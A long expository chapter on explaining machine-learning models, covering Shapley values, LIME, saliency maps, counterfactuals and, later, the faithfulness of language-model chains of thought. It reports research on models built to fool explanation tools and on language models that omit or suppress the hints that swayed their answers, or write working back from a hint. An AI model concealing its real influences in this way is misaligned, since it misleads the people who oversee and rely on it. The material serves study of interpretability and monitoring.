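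For this reason, most software fills in the missing inputs from many past records and averages the results. *Marginal* Shapley values take the missing inputs from any past record. This can produce combinations that never happen, such as a maintenance crew on site with nothing out of service. *Conditional* Shapley values use only values that are plausible given the known inputs. They avoid most impossible combinations, but they can give credit to an input that the model ignores. If the overload network used only the record of the parallel line, the crew record would still get some of the credit, because a crew on site nearly always means that the line is out.

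Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this in practice when they trained a simple model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. The conditional method gave shares to the other seven as well. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden characteristic. They also argue that having so many versions makes the uniqueness proof meaningless, and they recommend comparing with one fixed baseline. *InstaSHAP* (2025) disagrees, arguing that baseline and marginal methods greatly overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the statistical patterns in the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. The main practical obstacle is estimating what the missing inputs would plausibly have been,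 and the paper does this with models trained in advance to make predictions from tables.

The two sides are measuring different things, so better estimates won't settle the dispute. An auditor who wants to know whether the network uses the crew record needs a fixed baseline or the marginal version. The conditional version is for someone who wants to know how much they can learn about the likely output from the crew record. The uniqueness proof applies only after someone has defined v(S).

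"Interventional" can mean two things when applied to Shapley values. According to Chen and colleagues, people use it for marginal Shapley values, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a version that fills in missing inputs according to what causes what in the data. Anyone who receives a chart of Shapley values should therefore ask how the software filled in missing inputs.

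### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model to the black box near one case. The program makes many altered copies of the record, runs them through the black box and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

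where f(z) is the black box's output for copy z and π(z) is the copy's weight. The simple model is usually a weighted sum with a limit on the number of terms, and its weights are the explanation.

For the overload alarm, a very narrow version of LIME might count only the original hour and the three hours that differ from it by one condition. The best fit is then

g = −0.58 + 0.42W + 0.31D + 0.47M

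This is exactly right for those four hours, but for a quiet hour it gives an impossible probability of −0.58. If LIME counts all eight hours equally, the weights fall to about 0.19, 0.14 and 0.24, and the fit is no longer exact for the hour in question. So someone has to decide what counts as near. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, and they derive a way of weighting the cases that makes the same procedure produce Shapley values.

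Despite this, LIME can reveal serious mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages set aside for testing. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation could expose this without being precise, because the researchers could confirm the suspicion it raised by counting words.

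Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the black box behaves in a complicated way even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and telling the user the result. They also describe LIME as fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports that fitting these explanations involves sources of uncertainty that people should not overlook. The easiest precaution is to run LIME several times and see whether the top inputs stay the same.

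### Saliency maps

When the input is a photograph, the attributions to its pixels form a second picture, called a saliency map. Suppose the power company has another network that detects cracked insulators in drone photographs. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how fast the "cracked" score would change if a given pixel became very slightly brighter. A computer can calculate this for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network.

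Researchers have proposed many variations on the plain gradient map, often because it looks speckled. *Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values on the way back through the network. *Grad-CAM* produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers.

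If the map is bright over the photograph's date stamp, the engineers have a problem to investigate. A bright patch over the insulator is harder to interpret, because it may show where the network found its evidence but not whether that evidence was a crack, a shadow or the insulator's colour.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future.

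The overload alarm sounds at 0.25, so the analyst needs to run only three altered copies. The output falls to 0.20 without the wind and to 0.15 without maintenance, so removing either one silences the alarm. Without high demand, the output is 0.31 and the alarm still sounds. The operator can't stop the wind, so calling back the maintenance crew is the only available change that would silence the alarm.

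Nobody could have worked this out from the Shapley values. Subtracting maintenance's share of 0.25 from 0.62 leaves 0.37, suggesting the alarm would continue. Subtracting wind's share leaves 0.42. Both answers are wrong because removing a condition also removes the extra risk it creates in combination with the others, and Shapley values assign part of that extra risk to the other conditions. The largest cause can also differ from the available remedy. When the hour is compared with an ordinary summer hour, wind has the largest share and maintenance has none, but restoring the parallel line still silences the alarm.

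Counterfactuals leave things out too. A customer who hears that the alarm would have stayed silent without the maintenance may blame the crew, though low wind would also have kept it silent. A model with thirty inputs may have thousands of possible counterfactuals, so whoever chooses which one to present can choose one that suits them. The 0.15 is also only the network's output for an altered record, and it doesn't show whether restoring the line would prevent an overload on the real grid.

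### Randomising the weights

A program that only traces edges would outline the insulator, so a saliency map that outlines it may not explain the network's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and redrew the map at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal.

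"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of trained networks layer by layer and checked whether the maps explaining their outputs changed. It tested a large network trained to recognise objects in photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, barely changed even after every weight was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomised.

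The researchers also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks to memorise them. These networks got more than 95% of the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Some of the maps for these networks still highlighted plausible parts of each digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for explanations of a network that worked.

The bird remains visible because methods such as gradient times input multiply the gradients by the photograph, which already contains a bird. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) defends some of these methods by leaving out the multiplication. The maps from all the methods that did not modify the gradients, including integrated gradients, then changed when the weights were random. This is a fair defence, but without the multiplication, the values from integrated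 gradients no longer add up to the change in the output, which was a main reason for using the method. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead modifies gradient times input and a similar method, and its maps lose much of the bird's outline when the weights are random.

Adebayo and colleagues present the test as a way to reject methods, and it is good for that, but passing it does not show that a map is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image network, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the network really uses. That conclusion goes too far, because a program that placed bright spots according to the digits of the weights would also draw a completely different map after randomisation, even though its maps would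 be worthless.

### When explanations disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists counted it as a disagreement if the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or differed on whether an input had raised or lowered the output. They didn't expect the numbers to match, since different methods use different scales.

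The researchers then compared four gradient methods, LIME and a version of SHAP on real data. One dataset had only seven inputs for each defendant scored by COMPAS. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where the inputs are words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words had the same rank. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the area each score covered. LIME and SHAP both scored whole regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

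Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7%. Many gave reasons unrelated to the case, for example that a method had better theory behind it or that its paper was newer. Others chose the explanation that matched their intuition, which is risky because an explanation is most useful when it reveals that the model is doing something unexpected. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, comes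 from 12 of these 14 people.

Two explanations can disagree and both be true. In the overload example, demand ranks above wind when the analyst adds single conditions to a quiet hour but below it when the analyst uses Shapley values, and both rankings are correct. Analysts need to know what each method measures, and the interviews suggest that many don't know.

Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on the COMPAS records, as expected, because SmoothGrad is an average of gradients. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. If this works by making the model simpler around each case, the explanations may also become more accurate. But that needs separate evidence, because agreement trained into a model is no longer an independent check on it. The paper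 recommends using explanations alongside other ways of testing and debugging.

### Models built to deceive

A supplier may also want the explanation to be false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated as severely as possible, then tried to hide the discrimination. One model labelled defendants as high-risk if they were African American and low-risk otherwise. Another used only the racial make-up of a community to predict whether it had a lot of violent crime, and a third used only gender to assess loan applicants.

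The trick works because LIME and SHAP change inputs without doing much to keep them realistic, so the altered copies tend to look different from real records. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell them apart. Their model discriminated when a record looked real and switched to a harmless rule that ignored race and gender when it looked like an altered copy. The explanations from LIME and SHAP therefore mostly reflected the harmless rule.

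For the models of defendants and communities, LIME ranked a meaningless input that the researchers had invented as the most important one for every record they tested. For the loan model, it ranked a harmless input first for 91% of applicants. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the harmless rule used one input, the attack moved race or gender out of first place for 84% of defendants, 85% of loan applicants and all the communities. When the rule used two inputs, the attack succeeded for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. The models built to fool SHAP also discriminated less consistently. They gave the same answer as the openly discriminatory models for 91% of defendants, 80% of applicants and 75% of communities, while the models built to fool LIME gave the same answer every time.

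Later work, including *SHLIME* (2025), tries to protect LIME and SHAP from this attack. But an auditor could have caught these models more simply by running real records through them and counting the outcomes for each group. One model that fooled LIME labelled every African American defendant in the test high-risk, and no other defendants. A less extreme model would be harder to catch, because a difference between groups can have several causes, but the auditor would at least be examining decisions about real people.

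An honest supplier can have a milder form of the same problem, because past data don't determine how a network responds to combinations of inputs that have never occurred. An explanation that depends on such combinations may accurately describe behaviour that never affects a real alarm.

### What attributions cannot reveal

A better attribution method may not avoid all these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a class of these methods cannot do better than guessing at one important task, working out how the output would change if an input changed.

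An input's share of an output doesn't show how the output would change if the input changed. Suppose two models predict overloads from air temperature alone. At 30°C both have an output of 0.30, and over past hours both average 0.10. A method whose shares must add up to the difference between the output and the average gives temperature 0.20 in both models. But around 30°C, one model's output may rise with temperature while the other's falls. Someone who sees only the 0.20 can't tell whether a slightly hotter hour would make the alarm more likely.

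The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It makes these assumptions:

- The attribution method is *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is *linear*. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
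- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes some values outside the small range that the analyst is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

Now take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". Let its *sensitivity* be the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that it correctly answers "falling", and its *specificity* the lowest probability, over all the rising ones, that it correctly answers "rising". Then

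specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores exactly 1. The proof shows that for any rising behaviour and any falling behaviour, one can build two models, one with each behaviour, that receive identical attributions.

The theorem does not cover the overload network, whose inputs are only yes or no. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same argument would work for inputs with more than a few possible values. The theorem also does not cover LIME or plain gradients. Plain gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change.

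Shapley values correctly divide up the difference between a model's output and a baseline. They were never meant to predict the effect of a change, but people use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on how the treatments compared.

Another reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for networks trained on real data than for the pairs in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten networks, picked 20 cases and compared what the attributions suggested with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at telling whether raising an input would raise the output and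 whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the networks there were simpler. On images, every method was close to guessing. The reply is strongest for nearly linear models, since all these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The check never wrongly flags a model as sensitive, and it detects a sensitive one more than 90% of the time, provided that the output can't change faster than the inputs do. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs examined together, so the method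 won't work for all the pixels of a photograph at once. Finding out which single change would silence the overload alarm took three runs.

### Whether a simplified explanation can be faithful

Afroogh and colleagues raise a more general objection to explaining black boxes after the fact. They argue that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. So any explanation worth having must differ from the model, and it is either unfaithful or we don't know how faithful it is.

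The argument shows that explanations are incomplete, but an incomplete statement can still be true. "The alarm sounds exactly when high wind coincides with maintenance" leaves out every probability in the eight-row table but is correct for every row. "Low wind would have silenced this alarm" leaves out even more, and one run of the model confirms it. Narrow claims like these are easy to test. Problems arise when someone draws a broad conclusion from a set of shares, such as that the network treats wind sensibly or doesn't discriminate.

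The objection is much stronger for models with thousands of inputs, because people can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations. It is also stronger for written reasons generated by a language model, because they may have no clear connection to any calculation an analyst could repeat.

### A checklist for someone handed an explanation

People who receive an explanation often have no access to the model, but they can ask the supplier or analyst to run most of the following checks. An explanation that passes them may still not help anyone make a better decision.

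1. Ask what the explanation compares this case with. If the answer is "the average" or "zero", ask what that means for each input, and whether another reasonable comparison changes the order.
2. Ask how the software removed inputs, and look at a few of the altered records. If an engineer would call them impossible, the explanation may describe behaviour that never occurs in use.
3. Turn the explanation into a prediction and test it. If it names wind as decisive, run the same hour with low wind. Also change an input that it calls unimportant, since a share near zero doesn't prove that the input has no effect.
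4. Run the method again with a new random sample and slightly different settings. Ignore any ranking that doesn't survive.
5. For a saliency map, ask to see the map of the same photograph after someone has randomised the network's weights. If the two look alike, discard the method.
6. Don't accept an attribution as evidence that a model is fair. Ask for its decisions on real records, broken down by group.
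7. If the explanation is meant to suggest a remedy, ask for changes that someone could actually make, and run the model with each of them. Change any other inputs that would change at the same time. If the crew leaves when the parallel line comes back, the altered record should show both.

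## Language models: the reasons they state and what can be read inside them

An analyst had to work out why the overload network gave 0.62, whereas a language model gives reasons in fluent prose along with its advice. Suppose the power company also uses a language model to read the weather forecast, the maintenance log and the control room's messages, and to recommend whether to call the maintenance crew back. One afternoon it recommends leaving the crew at work and gives two reasons: the wind should stay moderate, and demand is falling. One of the messages it read came from a senior engineer who thinks the line will be fine, but the model's reasons don't mention that message.

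### Why stated reasons are more output

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It produces its reasons in the same way as its recommendation, with no step that checks how it arrived at the recommendation. Because it learned from a great deal of text in which people explain themselves, it can write a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation is true of its own calculation.

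Reasons that a model writes after its recommendation cannot have influenced it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This reasoning can affect the answer because each new prediction takes account of the reasoning so far. But the engineer's message is still in the input, and it can affect the answer directly.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions a chain of thought must meet to be a faithful explanation. The steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them rather than on something else, and they must include every important cause. They also require the reasoning to be sound, though they acknowledge that a model may really have reasoned badly. This condition is better left out, because a user who wants to catch a mistake needs a true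 account of bad reasoning.

One obstacle to explaining a model's reasoning in prose is that a network does many things at once, while prose presents steps in order. A model asked for √144 may both recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and calculate the root. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought, the model still answered 12. Readers can sometimes see that the written steps don't match the computation. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, in a later step without mentioning the change.

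Many researchers rely on such text anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful. These included 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know why a large model answered as it did, so they supply a cause themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, they count it as influenced and look for the hint in the written reasoning. The result is

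acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

If a hint changes 30 of 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 30, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. The other 70 answers don't count, so if hints rarely change a model's answers, there are few cases to measure.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether language models disclose what influences their answers, using prompts whose worked examples always had the correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes Claude, used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25%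 of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 downloadable models, including DeepSeek-R1. The hints changed 10,276 answers. A language model acting as judge found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates don't show that newer models are more faithful, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result. Young thinks more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement partly explain the difference.

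A second way of counting, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. For some hints the two counts were far apart:

| Hint in the question | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
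| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The rule for counting matters a lot in the professor example. The keyword search accepted a phrase such as "the professor believes", while the single judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. The two methods can disagree because a chain of thought can mention an opinion, appear to set it aside and still end up agreeing with it.

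Models are least likely, by the single judge's count, to acknowledge the kinds of hints that would come up every day in a control room. The senior engineer's message resembles the hint about the professor's opinion, and a log of the model's previous advice resembles the hint about an earlier conversation.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately. Keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an operator who sees only the final answer misses much of what the model wrote.

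Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short account of a huge calculation leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to calling these chains false, since the steps they contain may have contributed to the answer. The objection is less helpful to the operator, because what the chain leaves out could be what decided the recommendation.

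### Tasks that need written steps

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more favourable view. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model plan or keep track of many steps. METR's experiments suggest that the scratchpad might contain enough for developers to monitor a model. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, some of the important steps have to appear there.

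Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how much small models rely on their written reasoning. For questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, they put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths problems, 22.3% on questions about academic subjects and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems, so the model depended more on its written steps when the task was hard.

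These three figures are hard to compare because the maths problems were given wrong numbers and the other questions wrong statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried wrong numbers on harder arithmetic, and 64.5% of the continuations went wrong. They attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty, but the kind of mistake seems to matter too, because wrong statements misled the model less than a quarter of the time on the same sort of arithmetic. A third model, trained specially to reason, was less likely to follow mistakes of any kind.

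This experiment shows that the steps a model writes can influence its answer, but not that they include everything else that influenced it. It also gives the operator a reason to read the steps closely on hard problems, where an early mistake is most likely to affect the recommendation.

Which tasks count as hard depends on the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models improve in this way, fewer tasks will require written reasoning, and METR's argument will apply to fewer of the cases users care about.

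### Tracing a computation inside the network

People with access to a model's weights can study its calculations instead of the reasons it states. They can record the outputs of every unit, called *activations*, as the model processes a question. A list of these is as hard to read as the 51 parameters and much longer. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to something a person can name. They then measure how strongly each feature affects later features and the model's answer. This extends attribution from a model's inputs to its internal parts.

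Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features worked like a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", while others calculated the sum. But when someone asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding one column of digits at a time and carrying. That method gives the right answer, but the reply left out the lookup table.

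This does little harm in a sum that anyone can check, but another trace is more worrying. The researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote several steps of working that ended in 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. An engineer who read only the working could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation of the hint.

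Jia and Mu point out that such tracing is laborious and has covered only individual examples. The features usually come from a second model trained to approximate the activations, so a trace can be wrong in the same way as any other surrogate.

### Whether single neurons are understandable

Researchers turned to these surrogates because a network's individual units, or *neurons*, seemed impossible to understand. One neuron in an early image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

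*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, the new explanation of the famous neuron is that it detected a V shape found in both cats and cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that about 2–4% remain unexplained. Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed step by step. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

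In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name John in both cases (the program is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to that fact.

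If these findings hold up, an auditor could trace an answer through the network instead of a surrogate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. The power company could then check whether the forecast or the engineer's message had led to the recommendation, even if the stated reasons mentioned neither. It would need the model's weights, or a supplier willing to run the trace. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. They also report that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples.

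Even if every neuron in a language model were understandable, there would be too many for a person to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one part of a model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 models and counted how many neurons each still needed to process one small piece of text. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Nobody can read that many neuron labels for each word of a recommendation. Software would have to select and summarise them, and someone would have to test the summary like any other explanation.

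The labels also need harder tests. The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues generated predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, most of which is unrelated to the neuron's subject. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

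Other tools for looking inside networks have done badly on a practical test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked one language model to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve the predictions. Their outputs usually included descriptions of both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The test did not include tracing through neurons, which might do better.

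### Checking the reasons in practice

The labels in this experiment came from making each edit and running the model again, which an ordinary user can do. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short piece of code that picks a random number and gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code had two inputs misleadingly named "max" and "min", and the model made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

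The power company's operator can treat the model's paragraph as a set of claims to check. The operator can look at the forecast to see whether the wind should stay moderate, and use an ordinary program to repeat any calculation. If the forecast and the demand figures are correct, and they are enough under the company's rules to leave the crew at work, the operator has a good reason to do so, even if the model was really following the engineer.

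More often, the facts won't settle the matter and the operator will be relying on how the model weighed them, so it is important to know what influenced the recommendation. Someone can run the model with and without the engineer's message, several times each, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it recommends leaving the crew at work in 27 of 30 runs with the message and 9 of 30 without it, the message had a large effect, whatever the stated reasons were. If the recommendation stays the same, the message may still have played a part, since another item in the input could have been enough on its own. For example, the maintenance log might contain the same engineer's opinion from that morning, in which case both need to be deleted for the test.

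An operator with an hour to decide won't have time for sixty runs, but the company can do them in advance on past cases to find out whether the model tends to agree with senior staff. During the hour, the operator can still check the forecast and the figures. Asking the model whether the engineer's message influenced it is quicker, but the reply is just more generated text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to better predict how such edits would change their answers, but they note that anyone who can run the edited prompt doesn't need to ask.

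## Interpreting an output for the decision at hand

An operator who has a true explanation of why the overload network gave 0.31 still has to interpret the output. Kott and colleagues would have the operator test the model's responses and weigh its advice against their own aims. The operator should first find out exactly what the model predicts, because it is often not quite what they want to know.

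### What the model predicts

A model learns to predict its *label*, the column of past results its developers trained it to reproduce. The label often stands in for something that nobody recorded.

The best-known example comes from American health care, where many health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to score patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for extra help, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

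The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among those with the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers such as poverty, distrust and discrimination. An accurate prediction of cost therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. To simulate a fairer selection, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black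 patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing the algorithm against future costs would never have revealed this. Changing a patient's race wouldn't have either, because race was not an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The table describes the patients to whom each model gave the top 3% of scores:

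| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of these labels is easy to justify, yet the last one nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients. Doctors' judgment did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and chance could easily explain that difference. Changing the label did much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label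 that combined health with cost cut this excess to 7,758.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that predicting cost was partly a practical choice, because hospitals collect much of their data for billing and cost is what they have. Users of other models should expect similar compromises. In interviews for *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), researchers asked data scientists how they knew they had picked the right target, and a buyer could ask a supplier the same question. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) considers how to check a finished model against several reasonable stand-ins and against something it should not be predicting, such as race. Sometimes there is no good label. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where each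 available label depends on false or untestable assumptions. If doctors withdraw life support, for example, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered.

The power company has a milder version of the problem. It might record an overload whenever the current exceeds the line's rating, even for a minute on a cold day when no harm results. The operator cares more about whether customers lose power. The company could look up how many past hours with scores near 0.31 ended in an outage.

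The prediction also depends on what people were doing when the company collected the data, as with the pneumonia model that made asthma look safe. Liu and colleagues suggest stating this explicitly, so that "predict heart disease" becomes predicting heart disease under particular hospitals' tests and medicines. Here, 0.31 is the probability of an overload if operators respond to such hours as they did in the past.

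### Changing an input and watching the output

Kott and colleagues recommend comparing the model's responses with the user's own beliefs. In their example of a system that advises people which car to buy, a user can change the income and the family size separately to see whether the recommendation changes. If the advice depends heavily on income and hardly at all on whether the family has three or four members, a user who thinks this is right has some reason to trust it.

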